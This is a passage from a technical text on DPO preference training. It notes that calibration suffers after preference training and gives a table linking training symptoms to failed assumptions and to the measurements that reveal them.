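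This behaviour follows from DPO's derivation, and it is useful for choosing answers but wrong for estimating frequencies. A developer who needs both can keep the model from before preference training for the estimates. Otherwise, the developer needs to check the trained model's probabilities against recorded outcomes, especially for rare events, where errors barely affect the usual accuracy scores.

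### Matching symptoms to assumptions

The table lists, for each symptom, the assumption most likely to have failed and the measurement that best reveals the failure. If a response's likelihood keeps falling, it will also eventually violate the bound on log-probabilities that Agarwal and colleagues assume.

| Symptom | Assumption that fails | Measurement that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen responses become less likely and worse ones replace them | The data cover the fitted policy's responses | Separate log-ratios for chosen and rejected responses, and a reading of fresh samples |
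| Win rate declines and held-out loss rises | Excess loss is small on new pairs | Held-out loss at each checkpoint |
| Win rate declines while held-out loss still falls | The data cover the fitted policy's responses | Win rate plotted against KL divergence from the reference |
| Ranking accuracy is low but generations are good | Training reaches the minimum of the loss | Each pair's loss against its threshold $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$ |
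| Accuracy is high but generations are poor | Coverage is good and excess loss is small enough | New labels on pairs sampled from the policy |
| Preferences reverse when the mix of pairs changes | The policy class contains the optimal policy | A second fit with the pairs reweighted |
| Outcomes are in the right order but have the wrong probabilities | The comparisons measure what the developer wants to learn | Predicted probabilities against recorded frequencies |
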